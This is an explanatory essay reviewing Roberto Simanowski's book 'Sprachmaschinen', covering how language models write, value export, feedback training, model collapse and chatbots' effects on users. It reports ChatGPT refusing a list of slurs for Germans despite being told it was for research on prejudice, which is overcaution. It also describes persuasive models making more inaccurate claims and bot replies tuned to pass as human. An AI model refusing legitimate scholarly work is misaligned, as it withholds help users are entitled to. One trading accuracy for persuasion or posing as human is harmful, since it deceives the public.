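# Roberto Simanowski's "Sprachmaschinen: Eine Philosophie der künstlichen Intelligenz" (2025)

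## What is the book, and where does it place language models in media history and philosophy?

*Sprachmaschinen: Eine Philosophie der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Language Machines: A Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence") is a 2025 book by the German media philosopher Roberto Simanowski about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An LLM can write because it has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. Simanowski calls the model and the chatbot built on it a "language machine" (*Sprachmaschine*), and asks what happens to a culture that hands much of its reading and writing over to one.

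Simanowski, born in Cottbus in 1963, is a scholar of literature and media. In 1999 he founded dichtung-digital, an online journal on art and culture in digital media, and edited it until 2014. He has held professorships in the United States, Switzerland and Hong Kong. His earlier book *Todesalgorithmus* ("death algorithm") deals with questions such as whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. It won the Tractatus prize for philosophical essay writing in 2020, according to phil.cologne's profile *Roberto Simanowski*.

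The Munich publisher C.H. Beck brought out *Sprachmaschinen* in October 2025, the date that New Books in German, in *German Non-Fiction Prize 2026* (2026), gives in its list of that prize's eight nominees. It is a paperback of 288 pages. The publisher's blurb, which the bookseller jpc reprints in its entry for *Sprachmaschinen*, contains the premise of the whole: every technology has the power to impose its own logic on users who suspect nothing. The table of contents on Schweitzer Online's *Sprachmaschinen* page has an introduction on "the message of the language machine", then five chapters:

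- *Autorschaften* ("Authorships"), on who is speaking when a machine writes.
- *Rechenfehler* ("Calculating errors"), on the machine's mathematical way with language and what becomes of truth in it.
- *Werte-Export* ("Export of values"), on the moral training of the models and whose morals these are.
- *Entmündigungsschichten* ("Layers of disempowerment"), on users whom the machine serves too well. *Entmündigung* is also the old legal term for placing an adult under guardianship.
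- *Fortschrittsfalle* ("Progress trap"), with the subtitle "Why the language machine was inevitable".

The book closes with an outlook on philosophical media literacy, which is Simanowski's remedy. He writes as an essayist. In the review *Die Sprachmaschine als kulturstiftendes Medium*, Filk (2026) notes that Simanowski's references include Kleist, Schiller and the nursery song "Hänschen klein" as well as Hegel and Cassirer, and finds that in weaker moments the metaphor threatens to replace the argument. This criticism is relevant below because several of the book's arguments start as metaphors.

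### How a language machine writes

An LLM processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token in its vocabulary has a vector, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. During training, these positions shift until tokens used in similar contexts lie near one another. In *Fortschrittsfalle KI* ("The AI Progress Trap"), a January 2026 essay based on the book, Simanowski gives the example of "king" and "queen", which often appear in the same contexts. He also gives a more pointed example, the German word for abortion, which is associated with "pro-choice" and "pro-life".

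The model writes by next-token prediction. It runs the whole text so far, including the user's question, through many layers of arithmetic that adjust the numbers for each token based on the tokens before it. This produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it and repeats the process with the longer text.

A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose a model could continue "the king and the" with only three words, "queen" with a score of 3, "prince" with 2 and "plumber" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 71, 26 and 4 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "queen" to about 88 percent and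 reduces "plumber" to below 1 percent, while raising it to 2 gives "queen" about 55 percent and "plumber" about 12. Simanowski's summary, that the words get more muddled as the temperature rises, is about right.

Simanowski is also wrong to write that the data from which an AI generates its answers are stored in the vector space. In training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights, many billions of numbers, to make the right token slightly more likely. After a very large number of these adjustments, the developers keep the weights, and they could delete the training texts without changing how the model writes. Germany's civic education agency, the bpb, publishes a plainer account, in which the models detect patterns in the texts and use all or much of the conversation to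 predict the next word. Filk is also more accurate when he describes texts turning into "statistical weightings". A model can reproduce some passages that appeared very often in its training texts, and many chatbots now fetch web pages while they answer, but neither involves looking things up in a stored collection of training texts.

The slip is forgivable in a footnote, and correcting it partly helps his argument. One mostly cannot trace an answer generated from weights to particular texts, as one could with a store of texts, so it is harder to find out whose outlook the answer reflects. The correction also partly weakens his argument, because he explains prediction by "statistical co-occurrence", the frequency with which words appear together, whereas a modern LLM conditions on the entire preceding text. If a user asks it to argue as a dissenter, the most likely next word is one a dissenter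 would use. So the step from "the model predicts what is probable" to "the model repeats what most people think", on which a good part of the second chapter depends, needs more argument than the co-occurrence explanation suggests.

A freshly trained model only continues texts. Given a question, it may well produce five more, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further, on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, until it replies helpfully, stays polite and refuses certain requests. Simanowski calls this fine-tuning the "second upbringing" (*Zweiterziehung*). The phrase fits because whatever outlook the model has comes partly from its initial training and partly from how its trainers later changed it.

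### A machine that founds culture

The book's central thesis (p. 24) is that the language machine is *kulturstiftend*, or culture-founding. The German verb *stiften* means to found or endow, as one founds a religion or a charity, so Simanowski is claiming more than that AI influences culture. He explains the word in a sentence that Filk quotes, saying that it makes a difference whether a machine writes what somebody types on it or "what it thinks itself".

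This thesis is aimed at people who call AI just a tool. A typewriter doesn't affect the content of a letter of condolence, but a chatbot asked to write one supplies the consolation itself, down to which memories are fitting to mention. If millions of people ask, the same few models influence how a society expresses condolences. The word "thinks" is stronger than the thesis needs. The thesis only requires that the content come from somewhere other than the user, whether or not the machine understands what it writes.

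The typewriter is an odd contrast to language models, however, because Simanowski takes so much from Martin Heidegger, the twentieth-century German philosopher of being, who disliked typewriters. Ott recounts in an essay on Heidegger and AI that Heidegger, in his lectures on Parmenides in the winter of 1942/43, complained that the machine tears writing away from the hand. For Ott, this makes the typewriter a medium that transforms thinking. On that view, no writing tool was ever merely a tool. A narrower difference remains, since a typewriter may change how people compose sentences but, unlike a language model, does not propose them.

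The thesis also differs from the fear of superintelligence, a future AI that surpasses people and escapes their control. Simanowski does not dismiss that fear, but the change he describes requires only decent chatbots that many people use every day. A perfectly obedient chatbot would ease the fear of a machine revolt but not his concern, since the fourth chapter is about what eager service does to the person who receives it.

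### Why the printing press is the wrong comparison

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered with a parody in which the Catholic Church of 1440 imposes a six-month moratorium on the printing press, for fear that common people will read the Bible for themselves. Simanowski criticised this comparison two years before the book, in *Narrative der Weltbeglückung* (2023), an essay in the monthly Blätter. He thought it was dubious and clearly meant to make anyone who criticises the product look like an enemy of progress.

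Other critics had already objected that the press was no black box and had no interests of its own. Simanowski agrees but says they too have missed the real difference. To explain it, he turns to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who wrote in the 1960s that "the medium is the message". McLuhan meant that a medium changes people's situation whatever content it carries. Simanowski's examples are the car, which gave people individual transport and then led without warning to the suburb, and the social web, which connected people across continents and then led them to perform for attention. McLuhan compared content to the juicy piece of meat a burglar brings to distract the watchdog. A follower of McLuhan who studies photography looks at how the camera changes perception and cares little what is in the pictures.

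Simanowski argues in Blätter that this separation of medium and content breaks down with the language machine. Because it automates writing on the basis of probability, the machine standardises text towards whatever has the majority in its training data, including what the text asserts and recommends. A printing press can print both Luther and the Pope, and the world view on the page is the author's. In the language machine, the world view is part of the medium, and people import it wherever they use the machine. Comparing the technology with the press therefore hides that it exports ways of seeing as well as ways of acting.

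His main evidence is a case from *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, a paper by Rebecca Johnson, Giada Pistilli and colleagues. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained mainly on American data, summarise an Australian bill for stricter gun laws. The summary included a warning about losing the right to self-defence, which went against the spirit of the bill and reflected that of the Second Amendment. The warning came from neither an American author nor a user's request. He carries the argument over into the book, whose introduction has sections headed "The Medium is the Message" and "GPT is an American – or a Finn".

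The gun law is an excellent example but thin proof, because it rests on one summary from a model that predates ChatGPT. The phrase "part of the medium" is a bigger problem. The same 2023 essay mentions a right-wing network building its own chatbot, and experiments in which changing a model's political slant was quick and cheap. Simanowski also concedes that clever prompts can restore variety. If so, the outlook belongs to one of several models, and depends on how a company trained it and how a user prompts it. The closest historical precedent might be a newspaper with a house line or an encyclopedia with an editorial board. Those also carried a world view into every article, and explaining that didn't require a new theory of media.

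When people use a language machine to write their letters, its opinions go out under their names, and they may not notice that the text contains an opinion. A newspaper publishes its opinions as its own and does not write its readers' letters. I think the argument is strongest here, although Simanowski's contrast with the press does not quite bring this out.

### The house of being

McLuhan explains how a medium can matter apart from its content. Simanowski turns to Heidegger to explain why language in particular matters, quoting his sentence "Language is the house of being" on page 11. Heidegger calls language a house because he thinks people live in it. In his view, people encounter a thing as something, such as a debt, an insult or a home, within a language that already has room for it, rather than encountering bare things first and labeling them afterward.

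If that is so, a machine that takes over much of the speaking is rebuilding the house people live in. Filk gives the strongest version of Simanowski's inference, that whoever rebuilds this house changes the understanding of being itself and not just an instrument. The German detectives' association BDK, in its notice *Sprachmaschinen* (2026), instead describes the machine as a seemingly helpful servant who moves in and stays. In practice the rebuilding would be undramatic. Certain distinctions and turns of phrase would come up in every draft and summary while others stopped appearing, and after some years people would have to search for the ones that had fallen out of use.

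That much is plausible, and researchers could measure it. Citing Heidegger supports the claim less than it seems to. He did not regard language as something that speakers manufacture, so it is unclear that a machine that manufactures sentences, however many, affects what he called the house of being. Bureaucracies and advertising agencies have also produced standard prose in large quantities, and anyone making this argument would have to say whether they rebuilt the house too. If they did, the language machine continues an old process at a much greater scale, which is a respectable but smaller claim.

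### The progress trap

After the discussion of what the machine does, the last chapter considers why it exists. In 2023 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, asked whether technical progress follows purposes that people set or has its own momentum, to which people end up adapting. Simanowski leans heavily towards the second view. Filk quotes his summary from page 10: "We keep building because we can. Not because we should."

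Simanowski adds that technology places people so that hardly any action other than the one it suggests seems worth considering, rather than giving them orders. He illustrates this with the proverb that whoever has a hammer keeps looking for nails. Heidegger's word for this placing is *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing", in which Simanowski hears the verb *stellen*, to place. He treats the term as comparable to the philosophers' "dispositif" and to McLuhan's "message".

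Simanowski discusses a German research proposal to have an AI reply to hate comments. Members of #ichbinhier, an initiative founded in 2016, already write such replies on Facebook, and like one another's posts so that the abuse sinks out of sight. Simanowski grants that answering back is better than deleting. But he expects an arms race between good bots and bad ones, in which nobody has a reason to listen to an opponent who is probably a program, and citizens who used to object in person stop thinking of themselves as people who object. He says the applicants had promised participation and respect, and he objects that "you cannot finance the right thing with counterfeit money."

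This is a sharp criticism of the proposal, but it doesn't clearly demonstrate a *Gestell*. By Simanowski's own account, the supporters compared automatic replies with automatic filtering and preferred replies because they don't restrict free speech. They did make a choice, though they considered too few options. Heidegger also meant something broader than the temptation to use a available tool. He thought that in the technological age everything, including people, appears as a resource to be called upon, as when a river is seen only as a source of water power. On that reading, the trouble with the bots would be that the applicants already saw public argument as a quantity to be managed before they considered AI. The hammer proverb leaves this out, but it can be tested by looking for people who have a tool and choose not to use it.

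Günther Anders, a philosopher of technology who had studied with Heidegger (Hannah Arendt Center, *Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders on Technology*, 2019), wrote in 1956 that our devices are "prior decisions" (*Vorentscheidungen*), made about us before our turn comes, rather than "means" we could do without. A student in 2026 can decline to use a chatbot, but can't avoid living among classmates who use one and teachers who set work accordingly. This seems to me the soundest part of the argument, because it needs no spirit in the machine. But it fits poorly with the rest, because decisions are made by someone. With language models, we can name the companies and investors who made them and who make new ones with each release.

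Simanowski draws on Hegel to give media history a direction. In Hegel's philosophy of history, spirit reaches its goal through individuals who pursue their own passions and know nothing of the plan. Hegel called this the cunning of reason. Simanowski speaks of the cunning of technology, and the chapter's final section is titled "Hegel's Spirit"; as Filk reports the idea, the spirit of technology realises itself through human beings. On this view, engineers think they are building a product but are bringing about something else. But Hegel could call history necessary because he thought it had a rational end, the growing consciousness of freedom. Without that end, it is hard to say what would make the process necessary. Hegel also held that philosophy arrives too late to instruct the world, which makes him an awkward guide to a technology still being developed.

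The combined argument is roughly that a tool encourages certain uses, these become so established that people no longer see alternatives, each newcomer finds the arrangement already in place, and development therefore moves in a direction that no participant chose. Every step but the last describes a pressure, which can be strong without being irresistible. The word "inevitable" in the chapter's subtitle comes from Hegel alone, and Filk objects to it as technological determinism.

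Simanowski's test of whether people are in charge is whether they can voluntarily stop at AI as a tool, as the physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark demanded in late 2024, and forgo artificial general intelligence, a system that acts autonomously across the whole range of human tasks. They show little sign of stopping. By mid-2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was predicting such a system within three years. Simanowski answers those who invoke the builders of Florence cathedral, who began in 1296 without knowing how to construct the dome, by asking who would board an aircraft whose landing gear has not been invented yet.

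Failing the test would not tell us which explanation is right, because companies that fear losing a market to one another would also refuse to stop. Simanowski himself calls AI a huge business and its entrepreneurs profit-driven. The two explanations differ in what one could do about them. Governments have no experience of restraining a spirit, but they have some experience of restraining rival firms by law or treaty.

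## What does the book say about authorship, truth and moral values in machine-made text?

Simanowski asks in his first chapter who is in charge of the technology's sentences, and in his last who is in charge of the technology itself. The first chapter's subtitle, "Who cares who speaks from the language machine?", adapts a line by Samuel Beckett. *Im Schatten der Kunst*, a text from the German digitalisation research centre ZEVEDI, notes that Michel Foucault opened *What Is an Author?* (1969) with Beckett's line, and that Roland Barthes declared the author dead at about the same time. Both wanted to loosen the author's authority over what a text means, but they were writing about texts that somebody had written. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer has an author at all, so readers have a reason to care again who is speaking.

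Simanowski had tried out one answer in early 2023, in *ChatGPT und algorithmischer Kolonialismus*, an essay published by the German civil-rights group Humanistische Union. He asked ChatGPT who had written its answers, and the reply was that its text could count as a "collective work" by the many people whose writing it had been trained on. He wondered how one would cite such a collective, and then asked who belonged to it. He put the share of Wikipedia entries by educated white men at 90 percent and thought they dominated most of the other sources too. The book has a section called "The world as author", and the earlier essay suggests that some parts of that world have written far more than others.

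Other scholars answer differently. David Schlangen, a linguist at Potsdam, collected their answers on slides for a lecture (Schlangen 2026). They range from "wrong question", because the program only manipulates strings of characters, to an artificial person who is just what it seems. The answers in between include a role-player, a mirror and, under Simanowski's name, a medium.

Calling the model a "medium" helps explain where the words come from but is a poor way to settle who is responsible for them. The people whose texts were used in training never agreed to the result and mostly don't know they contributed. The company can be held to account because it chose the texts, changed the model's behaviour afterwards and sells the output. So can the user, who asked for the text and may sign it. The description "the world as author" is flattering to a company because it spreads the responsibility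 over everybody.

### World literature and world text

Simanowski calls the language machine "the melting pot that stirs world literature into a world text" (p. 65). As Filk explains the idea, texts lose their cultural signature in the machine. Goethe, who had been reading a Chinese novel, told his secretary Eckermann in 1827 that national literature no longer meant much and that the age of world literature was beginning. He hoped for an exchange in which a German reader would still meet a Chinese book as a Chinese book.

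Filk also asks whether writing styles measurably converge, and says the empirical test is still to come. Researchers have now done much of this testing. Podbregar (2026) reports in *Wie künstliche Intelligenz unsere Sprache verarmt* that Zhivar Sourati of the University of Southern California and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 English texts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Linguistic variety fell significantly in all three categories they studied, which were creative writing, news and scientific papers. Sourati adds that the language became less diverse but not simpler. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a computing conference, reports that Sourati's team found that the core content of the texts stayed the same.

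An experiment can separate the chatbot's effect from everything else that changed after 2022, which a before-and-after comparison can't. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which some people wrote essays with access to a language model and others without. On a map that places similar texts close together, the essays written without a model spread widely. Heavy users' essays formed a small, separate cluster, while essays by people who used the model only for advice, or much like a search engine, were closer to those written without it. In a survey of about 70 participants, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were no less satisfied with them.

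That last finding should worry Simanowski more than the cluster does. People noticed that the text was not theirs but did not mind enough to be unhappy with it. The cluster calls for some caution, because maps of this kind distort distances and similarity scores have their own faults. One common score responds to the length of texts, as *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) points out.

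The world text is also supposed to erase differences between cultures, and two studies bear more directly on that claim. In Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha's *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 Indians and Americans were randomly assigned to write with or without inline AI suggestions, on topics chosen to bring out their cultural practices and values. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western patterns and saved the Americans more effort. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examines traces of writers' native languages in English research abstracts. These traces were weaker in abstracts from the years after language models arrived, and having a model rewrite the abstracts weakened them much further. The paper treats the rewriting result as an upper limit, since real authors don't hand every abstract to the same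 model.

There is convergence, then, and in the Indian case it has the direction Simanowski predicts. But "melting pot" suggests that the mixing happens when the model is first trained on the world's books, and an older experiment points to later training instead. Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with a raw GPT-3, or with a version of it that OpenAI had further trained on human feedback, a design that *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) also describes. The essays became measurably more alike with the feedback-trained version but not with the raw one, though both had learned from much the same texts. If this holds more widely, the sameness comes largely from the feedback training, which Simanowski calls the second upbringing, and a company could do something about it without collecting different texts.

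### True, probable, frequent

The second chapter, on "calculating errors", contains what Filk considers the book's sharpest thesis. Simanowski argues that a language model assesses a sentence only by how probable it is as a continuation, not by whether it is true, and that this probability depends on frequency in the training texts. Truth therefore becomes, in his words, "what the majority of people think about the world" (p. 91). Frequency takes on the role of what philosophers call a God's-eye view, an observation free of anyone's subjectivity. Filk usefully contrasts this consensus, which comes from counting, with Jürgen Habermas's view that a consensus is valid because people have argued their way to it.

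Like Simanowski's book, *Die wahrscheinliche Wahrheit* ("The Probable Truth"), a German book on AI published by Matthes & Seitz Berlin, describes the technology as replacing truth with probability, but concedes that machines relying on probability are right astonishingly often.

A small example shows how far the argument goes. Suppose 70 percent of the training texts continue a certain sentence with opinion A and 30 percent with opinion B, and a model has learned these proportions exactly. What users then get depends on how the program picks:

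| How the program picks | Share of answers with A | Share with B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest continuation | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | about 84% | about 16% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 2 | about 60% | about 40% |

The figure for temperature 0.5 comes from squaring both shares (0.49 and 0.09) and rescaling the results to add up to one. At temperature 1, the model reproduces the split of opinion in its training texts, and nearly a third of users receive the minority view. Every user receives the majority view only if the program always picks the most likely option. Simanowski recognised this in 2023, when he wrote in the Humanistische Union essay that companies set the temperature low because they trust the wisdom of the crowd and, for legal reasons, prefer a commonplace to a risky claim. On this account, the majority view gains its monopoly through a business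 decision, not through the mathematics alone.

The example also conflates how often a view appears in texts with how many people hold it. A model learns how often something appears in writing, and a few people may write most of the text on a subject, as Simanowski's own figure for Wikipedia illustrates. "What the majority of people think" should read "what the training texts most often contain in this kind of context", which is less memorable and may be a worse standard.

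Later training changes what makes a token probable. In mathematics and programming, developers let a model attempt a problem many times, have a program check the results, and adjust the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. The model still picks probable tokens, but they are now probable because they passed a test. In a standard form of this training, the ideal outcome multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose answer B is correct and gets a reward of 1, while A gets nothing. With β at 0.2, B's share rises from 30 to about 98 percent.

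In the same 2023 essay, Simanowski wrote that no AI can be more reasonable than the majority of its data. As a general statement, this is now false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three conditions each can be satisfied. Much research rested on the assumption that solving it takes exponential time, meaning that the work multiplies with every few variables added. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (October 2026) published a method that takes less than exponential time. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method without human input. The model cannot have taken this result from a majority of its training texts, since many papers in the field were based on the opposite assumption.

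Simanowski could reply that a proof is the easy case, because a computer can check it, and that he was thinking of gun ownership and abortion. That would be fair, but it limits his thesis to questions a computer can't check. Nobody can write a program that checks whether assisted dying is right, or whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. On such questions, the model has only the content of its texts and the preferences of its trainers to go on. The BDK, the detectives' association, summarises the book as saying that "often or rare" replaces "true or false". That is wrong for algebra but roughly right for much everyday prose, where the model tends to use the usual phrase because nothing tests it.

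### Incest AI

If people fill the web with model-generated text, later models trained on it will learn partly from earlier ones. Simanowski (p. 101) calls the result "incest AI" (*Inzest-KI*), and researchers call it model collapse.

When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare views disappear first and common ones take their place, mostly because of sampling. If a view occurs in 1 percent of texts, and a model that has learned this share perfectly writes 100 texts for its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the view. In that case, the successor can't learn it. A low temperature speeds up the loss. At 0.5, a continuation with a 1 percent share drops to about 0.01 percent in a single generation.

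Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was much smaller.

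In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) pointed out that people keep old texts when new ones arrive. In their experiments, models that learned only from each new batch of machine text got steadily worse. Models that learned from the original human data plus all the machine text since did not collapse, and in a simplified mathematical case the error stayed below a fixed limit however many rounds followed. But in *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed, also in a simplified setting, that even a small constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

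The "incest AI" prediction that models would degenerate into nonsense has therefore not held up well. Developers keep human data, filter what they add and, in mathematics, train on machine output that a program has checked. A milder form of the worry is harder to dismiss, because the remedy assumes that models don't influence what people write. If people who write with a model write more alike, the new human texts are also less varied. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha worry about this loop too, and want developers to deal with the cultural bias before the biased texts become training data for the next models.

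### Whose values?

The third chapter, "Export of values", is about the second upbringing and who carries it out. Simanowski (p. 23) speaks of "cultural imperialism by means of AI". In the essays, he starts from the old observation that technology exports culture, as the microwave did with hasty eating. The buyer of an ordinary car decides how to drive it, but a self-driving car comes with a driving style, and a machine that explains the world comes with explanations.

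In the Humanistische Union essay, Simanowski accepts bodily integrity and individual self-determination as universal values that people may invoke against a tradition such as genital mutilation. He regards economic independence and liberation from traditional constraints as a Western outlook falsely presented as universal. A company training a model has to decide which values to treat as universal, and many people would disagree with his division.

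Simanowski's main example is still GPT-3's summary of the Australian gun law, from the 2022 paper by Johnson, Pistilli and colleagues. According to his fuller account in the Humanistische Union essay, GPT-3 went beyond the warning about self-defence and advised Australians to urge their representatives to oppose the law. He attributes this advice to the American majority in the data. But in Gallup's polls from those years, more than half of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales. GPT-3 was more likely reproducing campaign appeals against gun control, which are common on American websites and reflect the views of the people who write them.

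GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is now outdated. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) put questions from international value surveys to five successive OpenAI models. The answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which fits Simanowski's heading "GPT is an American – or a Finn". When the researchers told the newer models to answer as a person from a given country, the answers came closer to that country's survey results for most countries, but not all.

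In a larger 2025 study of political slant, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers by 24 models on 30 political topics. On 18 of the topics, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The answers seemed less slanted when the researchers asked the models to be neutral. The study measures impressions, and an answer may seem slanted because the facts favour one side. Still, a model that simply repeated the majority view should not seem left of centre to a cross-section of Americans. Either the writers of the training texts differ from the public, or later training has shifted the model, and probably both. The result supports Simanowski's claim that models export an outlook, but counts against his claim that the outlook belongs to the majority.

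### Quotas for data

In Blätter, Simanowski described a dispute over how developers should weight data from the internet, and he returns to it in the book under the heading "Quota rule for minority data". Some would accept counting everything on the internet equally. Others object that this preserves the dominance of young white men online, and want to weight the data to match the offline population. Advocates of "decolonial computing" and "algorithmic reparation" reply that the offline world has its own imbalance of power. They want to give extra weight to groups that have had little say, as a kind of affirmative action, and they judge an AI by whether it shifts power.

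Simanowski recognizes that a model trained on quota data shows the world as somebody thinks it should be, rather than as it is. His example of such a view is critical race theory, whose standing, he notes, is disputed. He also describes asking ChatGPT for a list of insulting names for Germans. It refused in the name of respectful communication, even after he explained that he needed the list for critical work on national prejudice.

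Simanowski's dilemma is that a model repeats existing power relations if its data are left alone, but correcting the data gives it the norms of whoever corrects them. He writes that people don't know how to align a language machine but know that they cannot leave it unaligned.

Simanowski is not satisfied with the obvious ways to decide which values an AI should follow. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that each user could give an AI their own values. Simanowski calls this the ultimate filter bubble. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar proposal for Facebook, and Simanowski observes that letting individuals choose for themselves, free of their culture, is a deeply Western idea. Altman also dreamed of a collective decision, like the drafting of the American constitution, but Simanowski doubts that even one nation could agree on the text. China's solution is to require chatbots to reflect "core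 socialist values".

The dilemma is real, but one side of it is weaker than Simanowski makes it. Somebody always decides which websites to collect, which languages to include and what to filter out as spam or obscenity, so even an "uncurated" model carries somebody's norms, though less visibly. The choice is therefore between norms that a company publishes and norms that nobody wrote down. This doesn't settle which norms to adopt, but critics can at least quote the published ones.

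### Mathematical ethics

Developers used to teach models how to behave chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict their preferences as a score, and training pushes the model towards high scores. OpenAI praised the involvement of many people as a safeguard against concentrated power. Simanowski objects that the raters vote without giving reasons, so the winner is decided by "simply the majority of hands" rather than by the better argument. He calls this the mathematisation of ethics as well as of morality, because it counts people's moral habits and also replaces reasoning about them with counting.

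The arithmetic supports him more strongly than he says. Suppose a model gives two answers to a moral question equally often, and 70 of 100 raters prefer the first. The usual scoring method turns this into a difference of ln(70/30), about 0.85. With that difference in the formula for later training, and β again at 0.2, the model ends up giving the first answer about 99 percent of the time. A raw model at temperature 1 would have preserved a 70 to 30 split. Training on votes can nearly eliminate the answer that the other 30 raters preferred, and the model's answer won't show that they disagreed.

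Simanowski's argument is weaker when he describes the whole second upbringing this way. Companies hire many of the raters and give them written guidelines, so the raters do not judge freely. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, which its developers call a constitution. Such principles can contain reasons, and outsiders can argue with them, but nobody elected the people who wrote them. The objection to a model trained this way is the older one about who gets to write the rules, which has little to do with the mathematics.

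## What does the book say chatbots do to their users, and what remedy does it propose?

Simanowski also objects to what even a well-behaved chatbot does to its user, a problem that better training rules would not solve, whoever wrote them. He introduces this objection early in the book (pp. 30–34) with a story about looking something up.

### The obstructing librarian

In the story, readers used to look up a book's shelf mark in the catalogue and walk to the shelf. On the way they saw other books, pulled some out, became absorbed in a few and borrowed those too. Later they stayed at home and asked a search engine. They still went from link to link, each on a different path, and so discovered that a subject has several sides and that they could have asked a different question.

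Simanowski compares the chatbots people now consult to a librarian who knows every book by heart but blocks the way to the shelves and answers the question herself. He calls her the *Verhinderungsbibliothekarin*, the obstructing librarian. She gladly takes follow-up questions and may well mention several views, but readers get only her account. They don't learn how another librarian would have weighed the same books, or what they would have thought if they had looked through the books themselves.

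Simanowski concedes that knowledge always had gatekeepers. Somebody chose the library's books, and Google ranks its links by its own criteria and business interests. He still thinks a chatbot's direct answer is something new, and he describes it with a phrase from *The Dilemma of the Direct Answer*, a critical study published in 2020 by the computer scientists Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein. They meant a user's choice between convenience and diligence, while Simanowski means that the variety of the world shrinks to one perspective. Their version is easier to defend, because a user who asks a current chatbot for opposing sources with links will usually get them, although fewer people have a reason to look for them.

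The randomness of a model's answers strengthens Simanowski's argument here more than he notices. A model that gives the minority view in 30 percent of its answers, as in the earlier example, still shows each user only one answer, so no user sees that opinion is split. A page of search results could have shown the split to all of them.

Simanowski argues that even when a machine can sift material better and more efficiently than a person, the result sometimes matters less than the skill the person develops by doing the work. This is plainly right about a school essay, which nobody needs once the pupil has written it, but it is a weak argument against using a machine to look up a filing deadline. His examples are closer to the school essay. Google's NotebookLM summarises scholarly papers, with references to the passages, so that a reader can get through five in an hour instead of more than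 a day. Another app, TeraBox, takes a topic and produces an essay of some 7,000 words with a bibliography in about five minutes. MyLens does something similar for videos and even points out weaknesses in their arguments, using standards the user has not chosen.

Simanowski also fears that chatbots may weaken curiosity, since people tend to stop looking once they have a plausible answer. Some chatbots do suggest further questions. The AI search service Perplexity offered questions that other users had asked, and ChatGPT began to generate its own. Simanowski says these suggestions keep users curious, but users only have to click on them.

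### Counterfeit money

The fourth chapter extends the complaint from looking things up to dealing with other people. According to Schweitzer Online, its headings include "Communicative counterfeit money", "Unfair persuading", "The mistress and her servant" and "Protect me from what I want".

The counterfeit money is the automated reply to hate comments, from the research proposal that Simanowski also uses to illustrate the *Gestell*. Some replies would only have reprimanded the commenter, while others would have argued, for instance, that the commenter was blaming a whole religious community for what a few extremists do. Simanowski objects to readers taking such an argument for the protest of a citizen who cared enough to write it, not to the argument itself. He reports that supporters of such systems were asking how often an AI should post, and how much it should vary its posts, so that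 nobody would recognise it as an AI. Like forged banknotes, these replies depend on passing as genuine, and once people know that forgeries circulate, they distrust genuine notes too.

There is some evidence for this spreading distrust. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes a 2023 study of email replies drafted by AI. The replies were more polished and positive, but recipients who suspected AI trusted the sender less.

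The forgery lies in pretending to be human, however, and a bot that identifies itself as a bot might still change people's minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a model they knew to be an AI. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. But these participants were paid and had sat down for a conversation, unlike people commenting under a Facebook post. Labelling the bots would also not address Simanowski's other worry, that citizens stop objecting once a machine does it for them.

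### The obliging servant

A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory can presumably talk them into other beliefs. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Such persuasion is "unfair" in a fairly exact sense, because a person in conversation can't check claims as fast as a model can produce them, and the most convincing model may be one that gets more of them wrong.

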